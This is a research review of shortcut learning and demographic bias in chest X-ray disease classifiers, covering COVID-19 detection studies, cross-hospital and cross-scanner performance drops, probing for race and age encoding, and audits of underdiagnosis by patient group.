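During the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups built models to detect the disease on chest X-rays. Images of COVID-19 patients were scarce, so researchers often took them from one collection and the images of other patients from another. Any feature that fully separated the two collections therefore predicted the disease perfectly in the training data.

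DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, imitated this practice to see what such models learn. Their first dataset combined 408 COVID-19 images, collected from scientific papers and websites, with the 112,120 NIH images. Their second was meant to be fairer because both kinds of image came from the Valencia region of Spain. It combined 1,596 COVID-19 images from several hospitals with 96,270 earlier images from the single hospital behind PadChest. They tested each network on held-out images from its own dataset and on images from the other dataset.

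DeGrave and colleagues measured an AUROC above 0.99 for both datasets in internal tests, but only 0.76 for one and 0.70 for the other in external tests. The researchers were surprised that using a single region had not solved the problem.

The researchers then tested two explanations for the gap other than shortcut learning. One was that the networks were too complex, but simpler ones showed the same gap. The other was that "COVID-19" meant different things in the two datasets. Images printed in scientific papers probably show visible disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected person can have a normal X-ray. The researchers therefore relabelled the Spanish images, counting a patient as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained.

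DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps to estimate how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark left and right, arrows added to published figures, the edges of the image, and the outlines of the heart and diaphragm. The edges and outlines probably reflect how the patient stood and the direction of the beam.

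Saliency maps are only suggestive, so the researchers also edited images. In one pair, they swapped the side markers of a COVID-19 image and a negative image. The negative image's predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%, while the COVID-19 image's fell only from almost 100% to about 99%. When they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size instead, only four raised the negative image's probability more.

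Some shortcuts still worked in the other dataset. In both datasets, networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and the positioning of COVID-19 patients differed from that of other patients in similar ways. If more men than women have COVID-19 at two hospitals, for instance, a model that recognises sex will gain accuracy at both. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of the disease, because about half had disappeared in the external test and shortcuts might explain part of the rest. They measured the drop, but not how much of the remaining performance came from shortcuts.

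In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) tried to remove the more obvious cues before training. Several earlier teams had compared COVID-19 in adults with pneumonia in children aged one to five, so a network could have told them apart by chest size. Ben Ahmed and colleagues avoided the dataset of children's images and any images copied from publications, used only frontal views, and cropped each picture to the area around the lungs. They trained the network to distinguish COVID-19 from other kinds of pneumonia, which is harder than distinguishing it from healthy lungs.

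A network trained on COVID-19 images from Hannover and pneumonia images from NIH had an AUROC of 1.00 on new images from those two sources and 0.38 on images from elsewhere. The second score is worse than guessing, which means the network ranked patients the wrong way round more often than not. This could happen if COVID-19 images from other hospitals look more like the NIH images than the Hannover ones. A network trained on both kinds of image from the Valencia region scored 0.96 on new images from that region and 0.63 on images from elsewhere. It may have learned some real signs of disease, but its score on Valencia images still greatly overstated its accuracy elsewhere.

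Ben Ahmed and colleagues then trained the first network further on 80 COVID-19 images from Valencia and 80 pneumonia images from Stanford, and its accuracy on those sources improved. They suggested the extra training might help the network ignore differences between sources. But each new source again supplied only one of the two diseases, so the network could equally have learned a new shortcut. Maps of the image regions the network relied on were inconclusive.

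### Contrast and sharpness as cues

If cropping out markers and borders does not close the gap, the remaining cue must be in the picture of the lungs. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, suspected that the cues were contrast and sharpness, which depend on the machine, its settings and the manufacturer's image processing. These cues are hard to remove because disease also changes contrast and fine detail.

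They built a test for each cue from 46,894 MIMIC-CXR images labelled "No Finding". They split the images randomly in half, altered the contrast of one half, and trained a network to tell the halves apart. Because no image was labelled as diseased, the network could succeed only by learning contrast. A second network learned sharpness in the same way.

The researchers first checked both networks on COVID-19 data from Henry Ford Health in Michigan, where patients with and without the disease came from the same hospitals over the same months. The networks could barely separate the two groups, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.56 across five network designs. When the researchers artificially changed the contrast or sharpness of one group's images, the matching network separated the groups perfectly, which showed that it responded to the cue and hardly at all to COVID-19.

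Neither the sharpness network nor the contrast network had been trained to recognise any disease, but on COVIDx, a popular public dataset assembled by computer scientists, they separated COVID-19 patients from the rest with AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.81 respectively. On three datasets assembled by medical institutions, they scored between 0.45 and 0.56. The contrast network also separated artificially generated X-rays from real ones almost perfectly, which is a warning for anyone who plans to add generated images to a training set.

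Zhang and colleagues then trained an ordinary COVID-19 model on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford data, which is of similar size.

| Training data | Internal AUROC | Wisconsin | Valencia | MIDRC (several US institutions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The Henry Ford model performed much worse than the COVIDx model in internal testing but much better in every other test, so performance does not have to fall at a new hospital. The comparison does not show how much of the COVIDx model's failure was due to contrast and sharpness, because the two datasets also differ in other ways. It does support DeGrave and Janizek's advice, in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that every institution contributing to a dataset should supply both positive and negative images.

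### Separating the hospital from the machine

A new hospital usually has both different patients and different machines. Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024) separated the effects of the two in *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*. Two hospitals in northern Spain used the same model of Fujifilm machine, and the second also had machines from Carestream and General Electric. Three radiologists labelled all the images by the same criteria, and COVID-19 cases made up half of each test set, so neither labelling nor prevalence could explain a difference in accuracy.

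The researchers trained a network on 300 Fujifilm images from the first hospital and tested it on 94 images from each combination of hospital and machine. Compared with the internal test, AUROC was 0.098 lower on Fujifilm images from the second hospital and 0.189 lower on Carestream images. On the General Electric images, it was 0.335 lower, and the network did no better than guessing.

They attribute the last result to the detector's response function, which determines how the amount of radiation it receives translates into brightness. This function is logarithmic in the Fujifilm and Carestream machines and linear in the General Electric one. The explanation is plausible, but the study included only one machine with a linear response, General Electric's image processing is also different, and the test sets were small.

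These falls have a different cause from the ones in the COVIDx experiment. All 300 training images came from the same model of machine, so the network could not have learned to use the machine as a shortcut for predicting COVID-19. The images from the other machines were unlike those it had learned from. Castro and colleagues describe this as acquisition shift, and it can severely reduce a network's accuracy even without a spurious correlation between machine and disease.

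The researchers also trained networks on images from a second hospital or machine, keeping the total at 300 images. Replacing half the images with Fujifilm images from the second hospital made no significant difference to performance at the first hospital. Including 98 General Electric images lowered that performance by 0.080. In the examples shown, the network trained with the General Electric images also relied on areas outside the lungs. But its training data included only 202 Fujifilm images, so part of the drop may come from having fewer examples of the kind used to test it.

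### Whether newer tests still find a fall

Rafferty and Rajan repeated the comparison in 2025 with seven network designs and four public datasets. They trained each network on one dataset and tested it on all four. To reduce differences in technique, they used only images in which the beam passes from back to front, which excludes most portable X-rays. The table shows the average AUROC over six labels for DenseNet-161, the design with the best internal score on three of the four datasets.

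| Training dataset | CheXpert test | MIMIC-CXR test | NIH test | PadChest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.848 | 0.561 | 0.550 | 0.766 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.501 | 0.879 | 0.478 | 0.490 |
| NIH | 0.516 | 0.652 | 0.921 | 0.723 |
| PadChest | 0.646 | 0.578 | 0.814 | 0.944 |

Many of these drops are much larger than those Zech and colleagues found, whose networks lost between 0.05 and 0.09 when they moved between NIH and Mount Sinai. Surprisingly, a network trained on MIMIC-CXR did no better than guessing on CheXpert, even though both datasets come from American hospitals and were labelled by the same software. Shortcuts may be part of the reason, but so may differences in how each dataset's publishers processed the images.

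Rafferty and Rajan conclude that the pair of datasets matters more than the choice of network, but their results also include a large difference between two related networks. After training on MIMIC-CXR, ResNet101 scored 0.860 on PadChest and ResNeXt101 scored 0.485. Rafferty and Rajan used a single random seed throughout, so it is unclear how much of this difference would persist if they repeated the training.

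Decision thresholds transferred even less well than rankings. Rafferty and Rajan chose thresholds on the training dataset and kept them for the external tests. The DenseNet-161 network trained on NIH images then detected 99.9% of the findings in PadChest, but only because it called almost everything positive, with a false positive rate of 99.5%. Its AUROC on the same images was 0.723, so it could still rank patients to some extent, and a new threshold would have made it more useful.

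They also trained a network to name the dataset an image came from. It correctly identified all the MIMIC-CXR and NIH test images, 99.9% of those from PadChest and 89.7% of those from CheXpert. The differences between datasets that Zech and colleagues found in 2018 are therefore still easy to learn, even when all the images have the same view.

The seven designs are conventional image networks, the newest from 2022, and each was trained on a single dataset. Larger models trained on images from many hospitals may behave differently.

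*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025), a review of six studies published between 2022 and 2025, reports mostly small falls in performance. For example, AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.90 for a model that distinguishes COVID-19 from influenza on CT scans, and from 0.95 to 0.91 for a commercial system that detects prostate cancer on MRI. Six studies are too few to show what is typical, and none used ordinary X-rays. The review also misdescribes a nasopharynx study as a prostate cancer study, so its figures need checking against the original papers.

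### Other causes of a fall, and the missing patient groups

A lower score at a new hospital does not prove that a model used a shortcut. The labels may mean something different there. Zech and colleagues note that their software counted a Mount Sinai image as pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two hospitals. The patients may also be harder to diagnose. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients.

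A disease can change over time. *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* (2023) describes a test of an existing model on a larger, more recent set of images. AUROC fell from 0.73–0.78, depending on how the images were prepared, to 0.65–0.67. The researchers considered several possible causes, including vaccination, disease severity, and the patients' age and sex.

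Zech and colleagues note that an external test can also miss a shortcut that works at every hospital, such as using chest drains to detect pneumothorax. The strongest evidence therefore comes from studies that changed the suspected cue directly, such as those that used engineered samples or swapped side markers.

These studies rarely report results by patient group, which is their main limitation for the question of unequal errors. Zech and colleagues balanced prevalence between males and females in their engineered samples but gave no separate error rates for the two sexes. The COVID-19 studies by DeGrave, Ben Ahmed, Zhang and Menéndez Fernández-Miranda and their colleagues also gave no error rates by sex, and none of them compared age or racial groups. Rafferty and Rajan did compare patients by age and sex, but apparently only in internal tests.

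The missing figures matter because a cue for the hospital or machine can be correlated with patients' characteristics. Mount Sinai's patients were on average 16 years older than NIH's, so a network that gives higher scores to images that look like Mount Sinai's will also tend to give higher scores to older people in the pooled data. At a third hospital, the network might miss more disease in younger people, depending on which patients there have images that resemble Mount Sinai's, but an overall AUROC would not show this.

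## Probing studies: race, age and scanner settings inside disease models

Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. This showed that X-rays contain information about the hospital, but it did not show that their pneumonia model had learned it. Probing can show what a disease model extracts from an image besides signs of the disease. Researchers have mostly used it to look for information about patients' race, age and sex, and sometimes about how the image was taken.

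A disease model works in two stages. Most of its layers convert the image into a list of numbers, called features. DenseNet-121, a common design, produces 1,024 of them. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to give a score for each disease. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, describe a probe that reuses the first stage:

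1. Train the network to detect disease.
2. Freeze all the weights before the last layer, so that the features can no longer change.
3. Replace the last layer with a new one, and train only this layer to predict an attribute such as race.
4. Measure the new layer's AUROC on patients left out of training.

The result measures attribute encoding, which is how well a simple classifier can predict the attribute from the disease model's features. The new layer can only reweight existing features, so a high score means that those features contain information about the attribute.

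### Recognising race in medical images

The best-known results on race come mainly from networks trained directly to predict it. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) used patients' self-reported race as the label. Its chest X-ray networks distinguished Asian, Black and White patients, and its networks for other types of image distinguished Black from White patients. Radiologists generally consider it impossible to identify race from such images. The table gives the AUROC for each type of image.

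| Images | Same source as training | Different source |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.94–0.99 | 0.96–0.98 |
| Chest CT | 0.96 | 0.87 and 0.90 |
| Neck X-ray | 0.92 | Not tested |
| Hand X-ray | 0.87 or 0.91 | Not tested |
| Mammogram | 0.81 | Not tested |

The paper gives two figures for hand X-rays, for which the test set contained only about 140 images.

Gichoya and colleagues then checked whether something simpler could explain these scores. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, and breast density alone with 0.54. Density and age together reached 0.61, compared with 0.81 for the mammogram itself. The patients' diagnoses reached at most 0.61, and the networks predicted race about as well in patients labelled "No Finding" as in everyone else. A model that combined age, sex, diagnoses and body build reached 0.65 on data from Emory University, where the image networks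 exceeded 0.95.

None of these factors, as hospitals record them, is therefore a sufficient explanation. But an image may contain more detail than these records. Body-mass index, for example, is a single number, while an X-ray shows how fat, muscle and bone are distributed.

The researchers also degraded the images to find out where the information about race was. After they removed the brightest pixels, which include most of the bone, the models still identified Black patients with an AUROC of about 0.95, although some bone may have remained. Models usually performed almost as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole. Models trained on images filtered to keep only fine detail performed well even when the radiologists on the team could no longer recognize the images as X-rays. With low-resolution images, AUROCs were above 0.95 at 160 by 160 pixels and better than chance at 4 by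 4. Blurring the images reduced the AUROC to between 0.64 and 0.72.

These tests suggest that many parts and scales of the image contain information about race, so editing out one region will not remove it. But Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that they could not isolate any specific image feature that indicates race.

### How the X-ray view connects machines with race

Gichoya and colleagues argued that their networks did not depend on local imaging habits. The networks still predicted race at other hospitals, and when the researchers trained them on images from one type of equipment or one hospital location. The researchers also presumed that the hospitals behind MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert imaged patients in the same way regardless of race.

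In some chest X-ray data, the view varies with the patient's race. In the images used for *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), the beam passed from front to back, as is usual with portable machines, in 75.9% of images of White patients, 72.1% for Asian patients, 68.9% for Black patients and 66.1% for Hispanic or Latino patients. A classifier given only the view could distinguish Black from White patients with an AUROC of about 0.54. The view therefore cannot account for scores near 0.97, but it can still influence a network's predictions. Lotter's 2024 study of chest X-rays found that both the view and exposure-related processing did so.

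*RadDiff* (2026) goes further and attributes race prediction largely to non-biological cues. The researchers trained a network on 5,000 X-rays each from White, Asian and Black patients, then compared the White and Asian images using their tool for describing in words how sets of radiology images differ. This evidence seems too weak for such a broad conclusion, because the network may not use the differences the tool finds. Local imaging habits alone are also unlikely to explain AUROCs of 0.96 or more at other hospitals.

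The effects of anatomy and image acquisition can be hard to separate. In the generative AI study, the model predicted a higher probability that the patient was Black when the collarbones appeared lower relative to the top of the lungs. Their position on an X-ray depends on the patient's body, but also on posture and the angle of the beam.

The view matters for fairness because it is also associated with disease. In *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* (2026), an analysis of 112,104 NIH images, common findings such as fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart were more likely on front-to-back images, even after adjustment for age and sex. A model can therefore use the view as a shortcut, like the type of machine in the earlier two-machine example. If front-to-back images are less common among ill Black patients than among other ill patients, the model may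 miss disease more often in Black patients even if it doesn't use race.

A hospital can counter this by setting a separate decision threshold for each view, which doesn't require knowing any patient's race. In the two-machine example, with thresholds of 0.6 for the portable machine and 0.2 for the fixed one, a positive result would require the same evidence on both. This would have the same effect as removing the shortcut. The gap between groups A and B would close, mostly because the model would miss more of the ill patients in group A. Lotter found that setting thresholds by view reduced an underdiagnosis gap between racial groups in real X-rays.

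The X-ray view is unlikely to explain the whole gap. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) covers 117 chest X-ray models. In comparisons within each hospital, 114 of them had significant racial differences in false positive rates. Comparing only images with the same view reduced that number to 102, and also matching patients by age band reduced it to 88. Part of this reduction may be due to smaller samples, which make differences harder to detect.

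### The dispute over what encoding proves

Gichoya and colleagues concluded that models "appear to make use of" their ability to recognize race, and so produce different outcomes for different racial groups. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, by Yang and colleagues, reports a correlation between demographic encoding and fairness gaps, which fits this view. Glocker and colleagues object that a model's last layer may give no weight to the information that a probe finds, or may combine the features in a way that cancels it out.

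To illustrate the objection, suppose a network has two features. Illness adds 1 to both, while being in group B adds 1 to the first and subtracts 1 from the second.

| Patient | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Disease score (sum) | Probe score (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, group A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ill, group A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Healthy, group B | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Ill, group B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

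The probe identifies the group perfectly, and the disease classifier uses both of the probe's features. Yet the disease score is the same for both groups. If membership of group B instead adds 1 to the first feature and leaves the second unchanged, everyone in group B receives a disease score one point higher. The probe's AUROC is 1 in both cases, so it does not distinguish a harmless model from a biased one.

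Glocker and colleagues showed the problem on real X-rays by applying the same probe to four networks. The table gives how well the probe distinguished each racial group from the other two on CheXpert.

| Source of the features | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease model trained on all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease model trained only on White patients | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
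| Network trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Untrained network with random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on photographs had never processed an X-ray, so it could not have learned to associate race with disease. Its features still predicted race about as well as those of the disease models. Even a network with random weights preserved much of the information. Researchers can therefore conclude little from a disease model's score of 0.78 until they compare it with such baselines.

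The researchers also trained a network to predict disease, race and sex together. Its AUROC for race was about 0.17 higher than the probe's, but it detected disease no better than the ordinary model. This suggests that the ordinary model extracted much less information about race than it could have, and that extracting more would not have improved its disease detection.

Finally, Glocker and colleagues examined the directions in which the disease model's features varied most. The main direction separated ill from healthy patients and showed no visible pattern by race or sex, although younger patients clustered with the "No Finding" images. More sensitive statistical tests found that scores for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) were distributed differently in Black patients, for whom the CheXpert model was also less accurate on this condition. The researchers found no strong evidence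 that the model used race, but they warn that their methods could miss a weak effect.

If encoding race caused the performance gaps between racial groups, reducing that encoding should narrow them. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) tests this roughly with models trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested on CheXpert. Hiding everything except the lungs reduced the AUROC for predicting race from 0.623 to 0.566, but the average difference in disease AUROC between racial groups stayed at about 0.08. Adjusting the contrast left race encoding about the same, while the difference fell slightly to 0.07. These changes are small and may be partly chance, but they do not suggest a close link between race encoding and the gaps.

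### Foundation models and the classifiers built on them

The question has become more practical with foundation models, large networks that developers train once and reuse for many tasks. Developers often freeze the network and train only a small classifier on its features. A linear probe has the same structure, so any information it can extract from the features is also available to a disease classifier.

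*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023) reports that the features of a network trained on more than 800,000 X-rays separated patients by sex and race more strongly than the features of an ordinary CheXpert model. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025), a probe on a frozen foundation model predicted age, sex and race better than three experienced radiologists, who assessed the same 480 X-rays without training for the task.

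Acquisition factors can be even easier to recognise. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) probed classifiers built on Rad-DINO, a chest X-ray encoder, and identified the view with an AUROC of at least 0.997 in every version. For CT, *Learning Robust Visual Features in Computed Tomography Enables Efficient Transfer Learning* (2026) reports near-chance performance on a task that retrieved scans with similar features. The researchers suggest that scanner maker and scanning protocol may dominate the features, so the closest matches share a machine rather than a diagnosis. They did not test this explanation with a probe.

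Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, used 230,697 MIMIC-CXR images to measure separately how strongly a model's features encode an attribute and how much a linear disease classifier uses it. For each attribute, they fitted a linear regression that predicted the features from the attribute, then subtracted the predicted part. They retrained the disease classifier on what remained and recorded how far its AUROC fell. The table shows averages over six foundation models, and the last column is also averaged over ten X-ray findings.

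| Attribute | Probe AUROC | Fall in disease AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Removing the most strongly encoded of the three attributes reduced performance the least. The strength of the association between an attribute and a finding in the hospital's records mattered more, explaining about half of the variation in the performance drops. This agrees with the theory that training reinforces a cue only insofar as it helps predict the labels. However, a large drop does not prove that a cue is a shortcut. Heart failure causes fluid in the lungs and often accompanies an enlarged heart, so removing information about heart failure from the features also removes genuine signs of those findings.

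Removing race barely changed the differences in AUROC between racial groups either. The average gap between the best and worst of the four groups was 0.071 before removal and 0.070 after. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to differences in the findings themselves and to chance variation in the smaller groups. Averaged over findings, the four groups had similar AUROCs, between 0.752 and 0.767.

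Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, obtained a different result for age. They mainly studied privacy, and found that strong demographic encoding did not make it easier to detect whether a patient's images had been in the training data. They also removed linear information about age, race and sex from frozen features and measured underdiagnosis on CheXpert. Patients under 40 had a higher underdiagnosis rate than the largest age group. Removal reduced this gap from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points with features from BiomedCLIP, a general biomedical model, and from 13.6 to 10.1 points with RAD-DINO features. Overall AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.02.

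The two studies are compatible because Kim and colleagues compared AUROCs, which don't change when all of a group's scores shift equally, while Askari and Golnari counted errors at a decision threshold. Askari and Golnari's result suggests that the classifiers used information related to age, but all three attributes were removed together, so the change can't be attributed to age alone. The evidence on race was weaker. The gap between Black and White patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points with BiomedCLIP, but the confidence interval for the change included zero, and the gap changed little with RAD-DINO.

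Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers for eight labels on MIMIC-CXR, varying which layers of Rad-DINO supplied the features. They tested the classifiers on patients resampled to balance group sizes and disease prevalence.

| Layers used | Race AUROC | Differences in disease AUROC between groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.86–0.88 | Among the largest |
| 3, 6, 9, 12 | 0.94–0.95 | Among the largest |
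| 2, 3, 11, 12 | 0.94–0.95 | Smaller |
| 9, 10, 11, 12 | 0.95 | Smaller |

The early layers encoded race least but produced some of the largest differences between groups. If stronger encoding led directly to larger gaps, these layers should have produced the smallest differences. The comparison covers only four combinations of layers and one dataset, and it used AUROC alone, so it could have missed a threshold effect like the one Askari and Golnari found.

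### Locating the cue and combining several tests

An ordinary probe gives one number for the whole image. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) introduced OSCAR, a method for finding where in the image the cue might be. To check for a sex shortcut, for example, they train one disease model on data in which disease is equally common in both sexes, and another network to recognise sex. They then divide the images into regions and rank these by their importance to each of the two networks and to the model being tested. If the tested model's ranking resembles the sex classifier's more than the balanced model's, it may be using sex as a shortcut, and the regions responsible for the resemblance are the ones to examine for the cue. In tests that included detecting pleural effusion on CheXpert, the measure varied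 with how strongly the training data linked sex with the label. This evidence is indirect, because two networks can rely on the same region for different reasons.

*ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) presents a software package that runs many tests for shortcuts and counts how many flag one. On CheXpert, six to eight of the 13 tests flagged sex, depending on the foundation model. But three of the 13 always flagged a shortcut, even on artificial data that had none. Without those three, three to five of the remaining ten tests flagged sex. The package defines a shortcut as any information about an attribute that remains in the features once the disease label is known. Under this report's definitions, that is attribute encoding, so agreement among the tests does not establish that a disease classifier uses the attribute.

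### What a probe can and cannot show

A high probe score shows that a model's features contain information about an attribute. Researchers can use these scores to choose which attributes to study further, and they may discover a cue that nobody expected in an image. The score does not show where the information came from. A probe for race might respond to anatomy, the imaging view or both.

A more flexible probe may find information that a simpler one misses, so a low score doesn't prove that the information is absent. After Askari and Golnari removed sex from the RAD-DINO features, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.683, but a small neural network reached 0.994. A linear disease classifier might be unable to use the remaining information, but a more complex one could.

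Even when a probe finds a demographic attribute in a model and an audit finds unequal error rates, the model may not be using that attribute. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026), a study of tissue images, notes that a performance gap does not prove that the model used the attribute as a proxy. For example, a model could encode race but miss more disease in Black patients because of label errors. To show that a model uses an attribute, researchers have to change how much information about it is available and measure the effect on the model's predictions, as Brown and colleagues did with age.

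## Audits of error rates by patient group, and the dispute over their cause

In an audit, researchers run a finished model on test images and compare its error rates between patient groups, without examining the model's internal features. Several audits have found that chest X-ray models miss illness more often in some groups than in others, but researchers disagree about why.

### The 2021 underdiagnosis study

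*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known of these audits. The researchers trained DenseNet-121 networks on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and the NIH images separately, and on all three combined (707,626 images from 129,819 patients). They trained each network five times from different random starting points and averaged the results. The test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients.

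They concentrated on the label "No Finding" because a hospital might use such a model to decide which patients a doctor should see first, and patients labelled healthy would wait longest. An image received this label if none of its disease labels was positive, so a patient whose report mentioned a disease only as a possibility counted as healthy. They used the same decision threshold for all patients. The underdiagnosis rate was the share of ill patients whom the model labelled "No Finding".

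On MIMIC-CXR, this rate was higher for women than for men, and higher for Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. Patients who belonged to two of these groups usually had an even higher rate. Hispanic women had a higher rate than White women, and the highest rates were among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or insured by Medicaid. The smallest combined groups did not consistently have the highest rates, so a shortage of training images is unlikely to fully explain the differences.

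Women and younger patients also had the highest rates of missed illness on CheXpert and on the combined data. On the NIH data, however, the model missed illness more often in men and in patients over 80. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that they estimated the rate for the over-80s from only 37 images, and that the NIH hospital admits only patients whose illness its researchers are studying.

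The results by race and insurance come from MIMIC-CXR alone, and they exclude about 100,000 of its X-rays because the hospital recorded race and insurance only for patients admitted to intensive care. The racial gaps were therefore measured in a sicker population than the hospital's X-ray patients overall.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues considered whether the models were more erratic for some groups, which should have made both kinds of error more common in those groups. Instead, the groups with more underdiagnosis had less overdiagnosis, meaning that the models called fewer of their healthy members ill. The researchers concluded that the models selectively called these patients healthy. The evidence supports that, but the same pattern appears whenever all of a group's "No Finding" scores are somewhat higher and every group shares a threshold. The dispute is about why the scores are higher.

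### Prevalence, labels and age as rival explanations

Two letters to *Nature Medicine*, which had published the audit, questioned its interpretation. In the first, *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argued that the groups differ in age, in how common disease is and perhaps in how accurately doctors diagnose them, and that any of these differences could produce the gaps. Among women over 40 in CheXpert, for example, 7% of images from White patients and 9% from Asian and Black patients are labelled "No Finding". Among women under 40, the figures are 15% for White patients, 14% for Asian patients and 21% for Black patients.

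If a model can recognise age and follows the frequencies in its training data, the formula for training odds implies that its starting odds of "No Finding" will be about 2.7 times as high for a Black woman under 40 as for a Black woman over 40. When both have the same faint signs of disease, the model is more likely to call the younger woman healthy.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, whose original paper had already addressed prevalence, replied in 2022. They accepted that prevalence differs between groups but held that equal underdiagnosis rates are still desirable. If a model misses ill Black patients more often because disease is less common in that group, the missed patients still go untreated.

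The two sides are partly answering different questions. Unequal rates of missed illness can harm patients whatever the cause, but how to correct them depends on the cause. Bernhardt and colleagues argue that reweighting the training data or adjusting thresholds can correct for differences in age and prevalence, while correcting biased labels requires doctors to relabel the images. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues doubt that separate thresholds would work well, because combining attributes multiplies the number of thresholds, some groups are too small for a reliable estimate, and people's descriptions of their own race vary. They also note that equalising underdiagnosis alone is easy but could create a large gap in overdiagnosis.

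The choice of measure can reverse which groups appear to be at a disadvantage. The researchers also calculated how often patients were ill after the model had returned "No Finding", and by this measure the model did better for women and younger people. So few young patients are ill that a "No Finding" result is usually right for them, even though the model misses a larger share of those who are ill.

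Both sides suspect that doctors underdiagnose some groups and that the labels contain the same errors. Bernhardt and colleagues argue that an audit using such labels can mislead in either direction. Suppose that doctors miss disease in 20 of 100 ill patients in one group, and that those 20 are labelled "No Finding". A model that detects disease in all 100 will appear to make 20 mistakes, while a model that reproduces the doctors' diagnoses will appear to make none.

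However, the better model would appear to overdiagnose these groups, whereas the audit found underdiagnosis. Missed diagnoses could still explain the result indirectly, because a model that recognises a group can learn from such labels to treat all its members as healthier. A group that really is healthier would have the same effect on training, so it is impossible to tell from the labels alone whether a group is healthier or poorly diagnosed.

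The second letter, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and Liu, 2022), argued that researchers must account for confounding factors before they attribute a gap to a patient's group. Age, for example, explained most of an apparent difference by insurance. In the data for *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, patients aged 60 or over contributed 81% of the X-rays of people insured by Medicare, the US programme mainly for older people, but only 28% of those of people with Medicaid. Within hospitals, 116 of 117 chest X-ray models had significantly different false positive rates for patients with different types of insurance. Among patients in the same age band, the number fell to 18, and the typical gap was barely larger than chance would produce.

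### Resampling the test patients

Glocker and colleagues tested how far differences in age and disease prevalence could explain the racial gap. They trained similar networks on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, and set each threshold to give a 20% false positive rate across all patients. They then drew new test sets from the original images so that the racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and disease prevalence. The table shows the percentage of ill patients the models missed, first for any illness (using the "No Finding" label) and then for pleural effusion.

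| Dataset and error | Test set | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, ill but called "No Finding" | Original | 20 | 20 | 23 |
| | Resampled | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| MIMIC-CXR, ill but called "No Finding" | Original | 19 | 17 | 25 |
| | Resampled | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| CheXpert, effusion missed | Original | 23 | 22 | 29 |
| | Resampled | 22 | 20 | 28 |
| MIMIC-CXR, effusion missed | Original | 16 | 16 | 21 |
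| | Resampled | 15 | 18 | 20 |

Resampling removed most of the racial gap for "No Finding" but left the gap between Black and White patients for effusion unchanged, at 6 points on CheXpert and 5 on MIMIC-CXR. Age and prevalence are therefore a good explanation for the "No Finding" gap but a poor one for the effusion gap.

A change in prevalence alone probably did not close the "No Finding" gap, since Asiaee and Aryan proved that such a change leaves error rates the same. Age and the mix of illnesses are more likely causes. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that the ill patients their models missed were more likely than other ill patients to have a lung lesion and less likely to have an effusion. Since effusion is less common in Black patients than in White patients in both datasets, a larger share of ill Black patients may have diseases that are hard to see.

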